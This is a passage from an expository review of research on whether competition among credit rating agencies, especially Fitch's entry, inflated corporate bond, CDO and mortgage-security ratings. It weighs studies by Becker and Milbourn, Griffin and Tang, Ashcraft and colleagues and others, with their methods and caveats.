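None of these effects is large, and the second is only weakly significant, meaning that chance alone could produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. The bond estimates are smaller than the company estimates partly because they hold the bond's previous rating fixed, so they measure how far a single new rating shifts. Several small shifts could add up over a bond's life.

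The number of observations makes the results look more certain than they are. The main bond test uses 368,811 ratings, but Fitch's share varies only by industry and year, and there are just 24 industries. Becker and Milbourn allowed for correlated errors among ratings in the same industry and year, but not for errors that persist in an industry from year to year, which seem likely when ratings and market shares both change slowly.

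Among companies in the same industry and year, a 14-point rise in Fitch's share raised the ratings of those with above-median debt by about 0.23 of a notch more than the ratings of the others. Companies with more debt have more to gain from a good rating, so Becker and Milbourn take this as a sign that competition made the agencies more responsive to what issuers wanted.

### Yields and defaults

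Becker and Milbourn also used about 111,000 bond trades by insurance companies to test whether ratings tracked yields less closely where Fitch's share was larger. They compared industries and years at the 25th percentile of Fitch's share, about 13 percent, with those at the 75th, about 31 percent. At the higher share, the yield difference between bonds rated one notch apart was about a third smaller. Ratings there explained 8 percent of the variation in yields that other bond characteristics did not explain, compared with 14 percent at the lower share.

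Less informative ratings would produce this result, but so would investors who were less worried about risk. Fitch's share was highest in the mid-2000s, when investors demanded unusually little extra yield for holding risky bonds. When yields are close together, a one-notch difference in rating corresponds to a smaller difference in yield, even if the ratings are as informative as before. The main yield tests allow the average yield to vary by industry and year, but not the yield difference per notch.

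Becker and Milbourn also used defaults as a more direct test of rating quality. Where Fitch's market share was low, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years. Where it was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, so the investment-grade line seemed to have lost most of its value for predicting default.

These ratios come from the simplest version of the test, which doesn't allow for industry, year or companies' accounts. The coefficients imply roughly the following default rates over three years:

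| | Low Fitch share | High Fitch share |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative grade | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Investment grade | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Most of the fall in the ratio comes from speculative-grade companies defaulting less. Looser standards would not cause that, because if agencies moved the best speculative companies up to investment grade, the companies left behind would be riskier on average and the default rate would rise in both groups. Noisier ratings could explain part of the fall, because they would leave more safe companies rated speculative grade. But defaults also fell in the two groups combined, and a likely reason is that the economy was better in the years when Fitch was larger.

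Adding fixed effects and accounting data removes much of this problem, and the result still holds: the power of ratings to predict default falls by almost two-thirds between low and high Fitch shares. When Becker and Milbourn then let that power differ by year and by industry for reasons unrelated to Fitch, the estimated effect of Fitch's share roughly halved and was only weakly significant. When they averaged all the companies in each industry and year, the drop in predictive power was only 14 percent. The effect had the same direction in every version, but its size is hard to estimate because the sample contained fewer than 200 defaults.

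### What a third rating is for

Rating shopping is a poor explanation for these results, because Moody's and S&P publish their ratings of corporate bonds even if the issuer refuses to pay. The two agencies had rated more than 99.95 percent of the bonds that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn also left Fitch's ratings out of their tests.

Becker and Milbourn did find one hint of ratings shopping. Within an industry and year, bonds that Fitch had rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P, as if disappointed issuers had gone to Fitch for another opinion. But this kind of shopping should make Fitch's share high where the other agencies' ratings are low, and their main finding was the opposite.

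In *Tiebreaker*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) considered three reasons why an issuer might pay for a third rating when it can't hide the first two. The third rating might reduce investors' uncertainty, be more favourable, or help the bond satisfy regulations. They found the strongest evidence for the regulatory explanation.

Under the usual rule for insurers and banks, a bond with two ratings counts as having the lower one, and a bond with three counts as having the middle one. If Moody's and S&P disagree, a third rating can therefore raise the bond's official grade but never lower it. Suppose Moody's rates a bond just above the investment-grade line and S&P just below it. With only those two ratings, the bond is junk, but a Fitch rating above the line makes it investment grade. In 2005 Lehman Brothers adopted the same middle-of-three rule for its widely used bond indexes, which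 had not used Fitch's ratings.

When issuers added a Fitch rating, it improved the bond's official grade about a quarter of the time. When Fitch's rating decided whether a bond counted as investment grade, yields were about 40 basis points (0.4 of a percentage point) lower if Fitch rated it investment grade than if Fitch rated it junk. On a $300 million bond, that is $1.2 million a year in interest. S&P's published fee in 2008 was at most 4.25 basis points for most deals, or $127,500 on the same bond. If Fitch charged a similar fee, a third rating cost little compared with what it might save.

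Fitch's ratings had no clear effect on the yields of bonds that were not close to the investment-grade boundary. They also did not improve predictions of default over the next year once Moody's and S&P's ratings were known, although each of those agencies' ratings improved predictions based on Fitch's. Fitch gave the most generous ratings of the three, especially to bonds just below the boundary and to bonds that Moody's and S&P had placed on opposite sides of it. Bongaerts and colleagues think this may be a sign of ratings shopping, but only near the boundary.

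Fitch's role as a tiebreaker makes it harder to see how it put pressure on the other two agencies. An issuer who wants a tiebreaker still needs ratings from Moody's and S&P, so Fitch's sale doesn't replace one of theirs. The pressure must come from elsewhere, perhaps from issuers who could now refuse to pay one of the older agencies or bargain harder over its fee. Nobody has used fee data to show that this happened. Moody's total revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, but Becker and Milbourn point out that the growth in profits was probably concentrated in structured finance, and that competition could still have cut the future profit from each corporate client.

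### Did Fitch go where ratings were already rising?

Even if ratings shopping doesn't explain the change in ratings, Fitch's growth may not have caused it. Fitch might have found it easier to expand in booming industries, where company ratings were improving anyway and the older agencies were too busy to rate every new bond quickly.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch's share was related to the number of ratings in an industry, its total debt, the growth of that debt, or either of two measures of profit. They looked at the same year and at up to two years before and after, which made 25 tests. Only one result was even weakly significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

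They also considered whether Fitch had a high market share in industries where default was hard to predict, since ratings would perform badly there whatever the agencies did. If so, other predictors of default should also have done badly in those industries. But accounting ratios predicted default about equally well whether Fitch's share was high or low.

Their last check used an instrumental variable. This is a substitute for the variable of interest that helps predict it but, ideally, has no other connection with the outcome. Becker and Milbourn used a forecast of Fitch's share based only on its share in 1995. They drew a straight line for each industry from that starting share to the median share in 2006, which was 35.5 percent:

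predicted share = *s* + *t*(0.355 − *s*)/11,

where *s* is the share in 1995 and *t* is the number of years since then. An industry that started at 5 percent has a predicted share of about 19 percent in 2000. One that started at 25 percent has a predicted share of about 30 percent. Nothing that happened to ratings after 1995 could have affected the forecast.

Ratings were higher where Fitch's predicted share was higher, but the estimates are implausibly large. A 14-point rise in Fitch's share raises company ratings by 0.8 to 2 notches, depending on the controls, compared with 0.19 of a notch in the basic test. Becker and Milbourn argue that the basic test may understate the effect, because Fitch's share is a noisy measure and companies with low ratings seek Fitch out. They still advise against reading much into the size of the estimates.

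A more likely reason for the large numbers is that the test picks up long trends in ratings that Fitch did not cause. After accounting for the industry and year constants, all that remains of the forecast is −*st*/11, a straight line that falls faster in industries where Fitch started out strong. The test therefore measures whether ratings drifted down over the decade in those industries compared with the rest. Finance was one of those industries. If finance companies' ratings drifted down relative to other companies' for reasons unrelated to Fitch, the test would still attribute the difference to Fitch. Using a forecast made in 1995 rules out some kinds of reverse causation but does not remove the effect of long trends.

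The 1995 shares are also doubtful. Mergent, which supplied the ratings data, told Bongaerts and colleagues that its records from before 2000 were incomplete. The share of bond issues rated by S&P in its data jumps from 58 percent at the end of 1999 to 94 percent in 2000, which can't be real. Because S&P ratings are missing, Fitch's early shares are probably too high, and by different amounts in different industries. The rating-level tests that used only later years avoid this problem, but the instrument depends on the early data.

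### A reexamination finds nothing

In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but controlled for unobserved industry characteristics that might affect both that share and companies' ratings. With that control, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not lead to rating inflation in corporate bonds.

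The industry constants remove permanent differences between industries, so a hidden characteristic can create a false result only if it changes over time. Suppose property companies gradually moved to longer leases with more reliable tenants. Analysts would raise their ratings, even if accounting ratios barely changed. If the companies also started selling bonds to insurers that prefer a third rating, Fitch's share would rise too. Ratings and Fitch's share would move together without either affecting the other.

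Becker and Milbourn's checks make some explanations of this kind unlikely, since a hidden change in an industry might well show up in its debt or profits. But the checks cannot cover every possibility, and Becker and Milbourn acknowledged that this objection was harder to rule out. They could show that several plausible causes did not explain Fitch's uneven growth, but could not identify what did. Fitch's managers presumably had reasons to pursue some industries before others, and without knowing those reasons, it is hard to say that they were unrelated to credit quality.

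The result for indebted companies is harder to attribute to a hidden change, because it compares companies in the same industry and year. A change that affected all of an industry's companies equally could not produce it. The change would have to help indebted companies more than others, which is plausible because a steadier business matters more to a company with large debts to pay.

Bae, Kang and Wang's null result concerns the level of ratings, so it doesn't by itself overturn the findings on yields and defaults. But those findings have the weaknesses described above, and an unobserved change in an industry could affect them too. In their 2017 review, Bae and colleagues called the effect of competition on corporate ratings an open question.

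Bae has also found evidence that competition may inflate ratings. The same review describes a study he and others did of ratings that DBRS, a Canadian agency, issued between 2004 and 2012. DBRS seemed to rate Canadian bonds higher where it faced more competition from the three big American agencies, especially when the issuer relied heavily on debt. Investors gave less weight to DBRS's ratings than to those of the big agencies, particularly where competition was strongest. DBRS was a small agency facing much larger ones, so losing a client may have hurt it more than damaging its reputation. Moody's and S&P were in the opposite position when Fitch arrived, as large agencies facing a smaller one.

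### Market power in 27 countries

The American market has had the same few agencies for decades, so it offers little variation in competition to study. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) examines S&P's ratings of 3,714 non-financial companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. In many of these markets, S&P competed with local agencies and its market share rose and fell considerably.

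They found that S&P had become much stricter. After they allowed for companies' finances and the state of the economy, American companies' ratings were 2.6 notches lower in 2016 than in 1994, and ratings elsewhere were 4.3 notches lower. Companies had not become more likely to default, and in the United States the default rate had fallen. S&P was also strictest where its market share was high, and its share rose before its ratings became stricter. A one-standard-deviation rise in its share went with ratings 0.64 of a notch lower in the United States and 1.34 notches lower in the other markets.

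This agrees with Becker and Milbourn's finding, because it implies that agencies facing less competition set tougher standards. The estimates are also several times larger. But S&P's market share and its strictness both grew over the same two decades, so anything else that grew steadily over those years could produce the same correlation. Hung and colleagues tried to address this by following a fixed set of companies and by relating changes in ratings to changes in market share.

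The study also used the SEC's 2007 decision to give NRSRO status to Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR), a local competitor. The big American agencies' ratings of Japanese companies then became more generous compared with their ratings of other companies in the region. The decision looks like a fairly clean test because the SEC was acting on a new American law, not on anything S&P had done in Japan. The timing is less clean, since S&P's share in Japan had begun to fall about three years earlier. According to HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where two of the study's authors worked, that share rose from 31 percent in 1994 to 79 percent in 2004 and then fell gradually to 29 percent in 2018.

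Evidence from inside Moody's rating process is more persuasive. Moody's analysts start with a grade based on a company's published accounts, correct the accounting figures, and then adjust the grade for things the accounts don't capture, such as the quality of management. This last step leaves the most room for judgement, and Hung and colleagues found that analysts made harsher adjustments in it where Moody's had a larger market share. Changes in companies' accounts can't easily explain this, though analysts might have known about risks that the researchers couldn't see.

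Stricter ratings aren't always better. HKUST's summary calls the ratings "overly stringent" and says investors partly corrected for this when they priced the bonds. Companies whose ratings seemed too low for their finances borrowed less afterwards and were more likely to give up their ratings. An agency with little competition may protect its reputation by being too harsh, because people blame it far more for missing a default than for a rating one notch too low.

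The effect of a new agency's entry seems to depend on which agency enters, as some theoretical models predict. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds signs that DBRS was relatively lenient in rating governments, though growing pressure from regulators weakened any tendency among agencies to inflate ratings for market share. S&P, by contrast, was stricter than the incumbent when it entered the market for rating insurers.

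### How much of the finding survives

The evidence that competition from Fitch made corporate ratings worse is weaker than Becker and Milbourn's paper suggests, but it isn't negligible. All three of their measures indicated lower quality where Fitch's share was higher, and the international study found the same relationship in different data. But Bae, Kang and Wang show that the effect on rating levels depends on how one controls for changes within industries, and nobody has found a source of variation in Fitch's share that is clearly unrelated to credit quality. A small effect seems more likely than none. The better-controlled estimates are about a tenth of a notch for a typical rise in Fitch's share.

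A tenth of a notch is also small compared with the long tightening of standards that Hung and colleagues describe. If standards for American companies were becoming stricter throughout these years, competition from Fitch would have slowed the tightening in some industries without making an A-rated company riskier in 2006 than in 1995. This would still hurt anyone who relies on grades to mean the same thing in every industry, but it is very different from the usual account, in which agencies raced to lower their standards.

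None of this evidence covers structured finance. Becker and Milbourn excluded mortgage securities and CDOs from their data. They could not have run the same test on them because Fitch already had a substantial share of that market early on, so there was no comparable period of entry to study.

The small effect in corporate bonds does not imply a small effect in structured finance. Moody's and S&P can rate a steel company from its published accounts, but the issuer of a mortgage security could prevent a rating by withholding information about the loans.

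## CDO ratings: what deal-level data show

Outsiders can check a CDO rating against the agency's own evidence more easily than a corporate rating, which depends heavily on judgment. The agencies published their modeling methods, and their reports on individual deals listed many of the models' inputs. Economists have used these reports to compare the size of the AAA tranche that a model allowed with the size the agency approved, and to test whether the difference depended on a competing agency's assessment.

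### From a pool of loans to a AAA tranche

The agency assigns each asset in the pool a probability of default, usually from the asset's own rating, and assumes a correlation between defaults. It then simulates the pool thousands of times to estimate how likely each level of defaults is.

Fitch allowed a seven-year AAA tranche at most a 0.08 percent chance of default. The scenario default rate for that tranche is the default rate that the pool has only a 0.08 percent chance of exceeding. Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with an independent 10 percent chance of defaulting within seven years. On average, ten loans will default, and the chance that more than 20 do is about 0.08 percent. The scenario default rate is therefore 20 percent. If defaulted loans pay nothing, then under the model the AAA tranche can be up to 80 percent of the pool. If defaults were correlated, it would have to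 be smaller.

The bank arranging the deal also runs a cash-flow analysis, which accounts for interest payments, the timing of defaults and the money recovered from defaulted loans. This produces a break-even default rate, the highest rate at which the tranche still pays in full and on time. A tranche with a break-even rate of 30.7 percent qualifies for AAA if the scenario default rate is 30 percent.

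The agency's rating committee can also consider things outside the model, such as the experience of the CDO's manager. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) defines an adjustment as the actual AAA share of a deal minus the share implied by the scenario default rate. A scenario default rate of 30 percent implies a AAA share of 70 percent, so if the agency approves a AAA tranche of 80 percent, the adjustment is 10 percentage points.

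### S&P's adjustments

Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs sold between 1997 and 2007, using data from one agency that they later identified as S&P. S&P's model implied an average AAA share of 63.4 percent, but the actual average was 75.5 percent, an adjustment of 12.1 percentage points. S&P adjusted the AAA share upward in 84 percent of deals. The adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004 and then grew every year, reaching 18.2 points in 2007.

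S&P made the largest adjustments to the deals with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6 percent AAA and S&P added another 26.8 percentage points, while in the top fifth it added almost nothing. The manager's experience, insurance and other safeguards explained very little of this pattern. In the 408 deals where Griffin and Tang could check the cash-flow analysis, adjustments were smaller where the break-even rate exceeded the scenario rate by more, the opposite of what would be expected if S&P had made them by giving that analysis more weight.

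The average adjustment may still exaggerate the problem. Griffin and Tang use default rates and loss rates interchangeably, but the two differ when a pool recovers money from defaulted loans. The average scenario default rate was about 37 percent. If that figure counts defaults before recoveries, and 40 percent of the defaulted money is recovered, the pool loses only 22 percent. The AAA tranche could then be 78 percent of the pool, slightly more than S&P approved. So the growth of the adjustments and their relation to later performance are better evidence than their average size. The same doubt applies to Griffin and Tang's estimate that the AAA tranches deserved BBB on average and that the higher ratings made the CDOs in their sample look $86 billion more valuable than they were.

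By July 2009, S&P had downgraded AAA tranches further in deals with larger adjustments, even compared with CDOs of the same type and year. In the version of the paper published in 2012, Griffin and Tang again found that larger adjustments were followed by more severe downgrades.

Griffin and Tang also found that S&P had not applied its published default standard. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA ratings on deals completed before April 2007 met the AAA limit, while about 92 percent met only the looser AA limit. Around April 1, 2007, S&P began to apply the published limit to new deals, but kept the looser one when it reviewed old deals. They found no announcement of a change. The looser limit added only about 2.7 points to the average AAA tranche, but arrangers often designed deals to pass by a very small margin.

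### Two teams using the same model

At S&P, one team rated new CDOs and dealt with the banks, and another monitored the deals afterwards. Both used the same model. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the two teams' figures for 355 CDOs, using only monitoring reports from within 180 days of the original rating.

The monitoring team assumed correlations about 15 percent higher on average and judged the collateral to be a third of a notch worse. Together, these changes raised the scenario default rate from 32.5 percent to about 34 percent. In about a fifth of the CDOs, at least one AAA tranche would have failed the test under the monitoring team's figures, but S&P had not downgraded any of those tranches by the time of the report.

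The differences were just as clear in CDOs whose pools were complete or nearly complete, so they probably did not arise simply because managers often finish buying the assets after the agency rates the deal. They also appeared before 2007, so the collapse of the mortgage market doesn't explain them, although the difference in correlations was close to zero at first and grew from 2005. The increase in assumed correlation predicted later downgrades, which suggests that the monitoring team's assumption was more accurate, but the change in collateral quality did not predict them.

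This comparison is good evidence that contact with paying clients affected S&P's assumptions. It doesn't show that competition was responsible, because a monopoly that earned its fee only by satisfying the bank could have behaved the same way.

### Different assumptions, same grade

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied competition more directly in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* by comparing S&P with Moody's. Their initial sample was 2,790 CDOs sold from 1997 to 2007, which contained $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Both agencies rated 84.7 percent of that AAA debt. Among tranches that both rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3 percent by dollar value.

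For 716 of the CDOs, Griffin and colleagues also had both agencies' assumptions. These differed much more than the grades:

- The agencies' estimates of the collateral's default probability differed by an average of 30 percent.
- Their default correlations differed by an average of 57 percent.
- When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions into S&P's model, the AAA tranche differed by an average of 6 percent of the deal. Moody's had the more lenient assumptions 63 percent of the time.

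Two agencies can honestly give a tranche the same rating even when their models differ, because the arranger chooses the tranche's size. Suppose S&P's model allows 70 percent of a CDO to be rated AAA and Moody's allows 80 percent. An arranger that wants both ratings can sell a 70 percent tranche, which qualifies for AAA under both models. S&P then makes no adjustment to its model's result, and Moody's appears to make a negative one. If S&P is catering to the arranger, it will approve more than 70 percent to keep the business.

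Griffin and colleagues examined how an agency responded when its model was stricter than its rival's. For every 10 points by which the AAA tranche under Moody's model exceeded the one under S&P's, S&P adjusted its tranche upward by about 7 points. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5. Neither adjustment would make sense if the agencies had rated honestly and issuers had simply chosen between them. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what the other would accept.

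The calculation can make adjustments and gaps appear related when they are not, though. An agency's adjustment is the actual AAA share minus its own model's share, and the gap is the rival model's share minus its own model's share. If every CDO had a 75 percent AAA tranche regardless of the models, adjustments and gaps would still rise together. Holding the agency's own estimate of risk fixed removes much of this problem. When Griffin and colleagues added that control and several others to the S&P test, the effect of a 10-point gap fell from about 9 points to 7. The Moody's test is weaker because it controls for S&P's estimate of risk instead of Moody's own. Moody's also kept its model's results private, so Griffin and colleagues had to reconstruct them.

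S&P's adjustments were also about 4 points lower for every 10 points by which Moody's model was stricter than S&P's. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers usually designed deals around Moody's model, since final AAA shares differed from its results by 6.5 points on average and from S&P's by 8.4. But S&P might also have had good information that its own model left out and Moody's happened to reflect.

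### What happened to the adjusted deals

The deals S&P adjusted did worse than the others. If S&P had made its adjustments for good reasons, those deals should have held up at least as well. An increase of one standard deviation in S&P's adjustment nearly doubled the odds of a deeper downgrade by June 2010, after controlling for the year and type of deal. The result was similar when Griffin and colleagues also controlled for the riskiness of the collateral. For Moody's, the odds rose by about a third.

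S&P also tended to downgrade a CDO further than Moody's did if S&P had originally judged the collateral riskier. The two agencies had given the same rating when the fee was at stake, but their ratings later diverged in line with their original assessments. Because the agencies decided on the downgrades themselves, these results partly reflect a return to their own models and don't directly measure investors' losses.

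Investors seem not to have noticed the adjustments, since yields on the AAA tranches were no higher where adjustments were larger. But they did value a second rating, as AAA debt rated by only one of the two agencies yielded roughly 0.04 to 0.05 of a percentage point more than debt rated by both. Griffin and colleagues estimate that 0.04 of a point was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, three times what a rating typically cost.

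Yet a second rating did not indicate a better deal. Deals rated by only one of the two agencies had 0.37 times the odds of an event of default compared with deals rated by both, after controlling for the year, the collateral and the original yield. An event of default is a breach of conditions in the deal's own documents, such as a missed interest payment. S&P's downgrades followed the same pattern, but Moody's downgrades showed no clear difference after the same controls.

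Shopping among honest agencies should have produced the opposite result, with single-rated deals performing worst, because a weak deal would fail to get a second AAA rating and go to market with one. If a stricter agency caters to issuers by giving way whenever it might lose the deal, weak CDOs get two AAA ratings as easily as strong ones. Catering still depends on the issuer's freedom to shop, which former Moody's managers described to investigators, so it is a response to shopping and not a complete alternative to it.

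I would put more weight on the adjustments than on the comparison of single- and dual-rated deals.

Only about a tenth of the AAA tranches had a single rating, and these may have differed from the rest in ways the controls don't capture. The gap in events of default came mainly from deals sold in 2006 and 2007.

### The opposite result for single ratings

In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) tracked the ratings of 30,499 tranches until January 2008. Tranches with one rating were 6 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than others of the same type and year, as one would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. Tranches that only S&P had rated did worst. In the raw figures, tranches with more ratings were downgraded more often (13 percent of those with one rating, 16 percent of those with two and 22 percent of those with three), but newer and riskier kinds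 of security tended to have more ratings.

Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the tranches, mostly of mortgage securities, that served as collateral for 534 CDOs, while Griffin and colleagues studied the tranches that CDOs themselves issued. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data also ended before many of the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues' data ran until June 2010. Among CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, the kind whose collateral Benmelech and Dlugosz had examined, Griffin and colleagues still found fewer events of default in single-rated deals.

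Both results could therefore be right. An issuer of an ordinary mortgage security might have shopped for one lenient agency, while CDO arrangers, whose investors expected two ratings, might have pressed both agencies to agree. Nobody has tested this by following the same mortgage securities to 2010. Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves doubted that shopping caused the collapse, because more than 80 percent of the tranches they studied had two or three ratings.

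### Estimating the effect of a rival

Huang and Li, in *The Credit Rating Game*, a preliminary draft, tried to measure how much competition contributed to lenient CDO ratings. They modeled Moody's and S&P as choosing at the same time between a lenient and a strict rating for each tranche. An agency chooses the lenient one if

*βx* + *δp* + *ε* ≥ 0,

where *x* describes the deal and the agency's relationship with the bank, *p* is the probability that the rival will be lenient, and *ε* is information that only the agency has. If *δ* is positive, each agency becomes more lenient when it expects the other to be.

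Huang and Li used 3,072 tranches sold between 2005 and 2007 to estimate *δ*, the effect of a rival's probability of leniency on an agency's own leniency, at about 2.7. In their model, raising the rival's probability from 50 to 60 percent increases the agency's own odds of leniency by about 31 percent. They counted 69 percent of Moody's ratings and 71 percent of S&P's as lenient. With *δ* set to zero, those shares fell by 32 and 29 percentage points. The estimated effect was larger for the four biggest banks and for more complex CDOs, which fits the theory that agencies are most accommodating when clients are valuable and when mistakes are hard to see.

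Huang and Li counted a rating as lenient if it started high and later fell by more than ten notches. Two honest agencies that had both misjudged the housing market would have produced many such ratings on the same deals. Huang and Li try to separate one agency's influence on the other from a shared mistake, partly by using differences in the agencies' relationships with banks and issuers, but these differences were small because both agencies rated nearly every deal. The estimates support the idea that the agencies influenced each other, but the claim that competition caused over a third of the lenient ratings is much less certain.

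### How much was honest error?

The main rival explanation is that the agencies' models were wrong, above all about correlation. According to Huang and Li's summary, Coval, Jurek and Stafford found that raising the assumed correlation from 20 to 40 percent could lower a AAA tranche to B+.

A large pool does not remove this risk. Suppose every loan's chance of default depends on the economy, and call that chance *P*, with an average of *m*. In the model that Benmelech and Dlugosz set out, the variance of the default rate in a pool of *n* loans is

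*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × Var(*P*).

Adding loans shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second approaches Var(*P*) and stays there.

If each of the 100 loans in the earlier pool has a 5 percent chance of default in a good economy and a 25 percent chance in a bad one, and a bad economy has a one-in-four chance, the average chance of default is still 10 percent. The correlation between any two loans is only about 0.08, but the chance of more than 20 defaults rises from 0.08 percent under independence to about 21 percent. An agency that wrongly assumed independence would give AAA to a tranche with a one-in-five chance of losing money, even if it adjusted nothing and favoured no one.

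Some of the mispricing of CDOs may have been honest error. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, used simulations to show that poorly specified models and short data histories could account for part of it. But the danger was known by 2003, when two risk specialists quoted by Benmelech and Dlugosz, Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai, warned that common models ignored the way economic shocks hit many borrowers at once.

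A faulty model can't explain the adjustments, since they measure how far the agency went beyond its own model. An analyst could still have made them in good faith, but their link to the rival's assumptions and to later downgrades makes that less likely. Even so, Griffin and Tang's figures suggest that adjustments were not the main reason CDO ratings collapsed:

| Main collateral | Average adjustment, in points | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
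|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 16.0 | 30% |
| Other CDOs | 14.7 | 63% |
| Corporate bonds | 10.4 | 24% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage-related | 8.1 | 79% |

The CDOs built mostly from mortgage securities had the smallest adjustments and the most downgrades. Among similar deals, larger adjustments went with worse results, but the kind of collateral mattered far more. The agencies had underestimated how badly mortgage securities could perform at the same time, and the ratings of those securities, which were inputs to the CDO models, were also too high.

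Competition may have affected the models too. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, and analysts at Wachovia said in 2005 that this generous assumption helped explain S&P's large market share. When S&P updated its method that December, it put tranches from 18 deals under review for possible rating changes. Fourteen of the 18 deals had ratings only from S&P. Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura, thought this probably meant that their issuers had shopped for the most lenient model.

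## Ratings of mortgage securities

The CDOs that did worst held mostly mortgage securities, whose own ratings were also too high. People often explain those ratings by saying that competition led the agencies to loosen their standards and that the looser standards caused the losses. Each of these three claims, that standards loosened, that competition was the reason, and that the loosening caused the losses, needs its own evidence. Researchers have to compare ratings with the risk of the loans to test the first claim. They need deals on which the agencies competed more or less hard to test the second. They have to work out what investors would have lost under the old standards to test the third.

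### Riskier home loans, the same subordination

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) examines 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals with 12.1 million mortgages, nearly 90 percent of all such deals issued from 2001 to 2007. Alt-A loans went to people who had better credit records than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of their income. On average, 82.4 percent of a subprime deal and 93.1 percent of an Alt-A deal had a AAA rating. Average subordination, the share below AAA, was therefore 17.6 percent for subprime deals and 6.9 percent for Alt-A deals.

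Subprime subordination rose from 2001 to the end of 2004 and then stayed about level until mid-2007. Moody's used similar figures in its defence, telling the Senate that it had raised the protection it required by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. But the loans were also getting riskier, so Ashcraft and colleagues needed a measure of risk that an agency could have calculated at the time. They built one in four steps:

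1. They took a random tenth of the loans in a large database and estimated how serious delinquency in the first year depended on the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, proof of income, recent local house prices and other facts that the agencies also used.
2. They repeated the estimate for each half-year of new deals, using only data from at least three months earlier.
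3. They applied the result to every loan in a deal and averaged, which gave the deal a predicted default rate.
4. They compared subordination with that rate, allowing for bond insurance, the geographic spread of the loans and the interest left over to cover losses.

Between early 2005 and mid-2007, AAA subordination for loans of the same measured risk fell by 13 percentage points in subprime deals and 3 points in Alt-A deals. Had the standard stayed the same, subordination would have risen as the loans got worse. The standard also loosened for the A grade and for the investment-grade cutoff.

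About half of the fall came from slowing house price growth, which made new loans riskier. The agencies say they try to rate "through the cycle", looking past temporary ups and downs, and an agency that ignored the slowdown for this reason would seem to become more lenient. But Ashcraft and colleagues found that the standard loosened considerably even with house price growth held fixed.

A more plausible innocent explanation is that the agencies reacted slowly to loan performance. Loans from 2001 and 2002 had fairly high early defaults, and loans from 2003 to 2005 had low ones. An agency that reacted late to these results would have become stricter up to 2004 and more lenient afterwards, which is what happened. Theories that agencies cater to issuers during booms explain the later leniency better than the earlier strictness. Ashcraft and colleagues call their results inconclusive about incentives,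 and their data allowed almost no direct test of competition, because at least two agencies had rated the senior tranches of more than 99 percent of the deals.

Ratings also did not capture differences between deals from the same quarter. Among deals with equal subordination, a 10 percent higher predicted default rate went with 8 to 15 percent more early defaults. Deals with many low-documentation loans did even worse. Both patterns appeared in every year from 2001 to 2007, so they began well before the boom peaked. In almost every year, the simple model predicted early defaults better than subordination did. That comparison favours the model, which was designed to predict early defaults, while ratings are meant to reflect final losses. However, the agencies had all the information used in the model, as well as information it lacked.

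The result for low-documentation loans fits Skreta and Veldkamp's prediction that ratings are most inflated where securities are hardest to judge. But the people taking out these loans were also becoming less creditworthy, in ways a model based on older loans would miss.

### Large issuers and wary investors

The ten largest issuers sold between 55 and 68 percent of new mortgage deals each year from 2000 to 2006. Losing one of them meant losing a lot of business, so if agencies catered to clients, these issuers should have received the most favorable ratings. He, Qian and Strahan (2011) tested this in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, using a sample that included 5,548 deals for which they knew the size of every tranche.

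Large issuers had a larger share of their securities rated AAA. In 2006, the median share was about 10 percentage points higher for the largest tenth of issuers than for the rest. After controls, an issuer with a tenth of the market had a share 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than a very small one. The difference was no longer significant when He and colleagues compared each issuer only with itself over time. They argue that this comparison discards too much information, because Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and General Motors' finance arm were among the ten largest issuers every year. The study also lacked full data on the loans, and large issuers may have been selling worse ones.

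Yields can be used in place of the missing data, because investors would demand more interest on a large issuer's AAA tranches if they thought those ratings were weaker than a small issuer's. In 2006, the spread over benchmark rates on AAA tranches was about 13 percent higher for an issuer with a tenth of the market than for a very small issuer, or about 10 percent higher when each issuer was compared with itself. The average spread was 1.47 percentage points, so the difference was 0.15 to 0.19 of a percentage point a year. The difference was much smaller in years when the market was quiet.

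By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' AAA tranches from the boom had fallen about 10 points further than those of small issuers, although this result did not hold when comparing each issuer with itself. An extra yield of 0.19 percentage points a year adds up to about 1 percent of principal over a tranche's average life of 5.6 years, so investors were charging for roughly a one-in-ten chance of the extra 10-point fall.

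Other evidence suggests that investors still trusted the ratings too much. In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) reported preliminary findings that prices followed ratings more closely than was justified by how well the ratings predicted default. Investors could still have paid slightly less for large issuers' securities.

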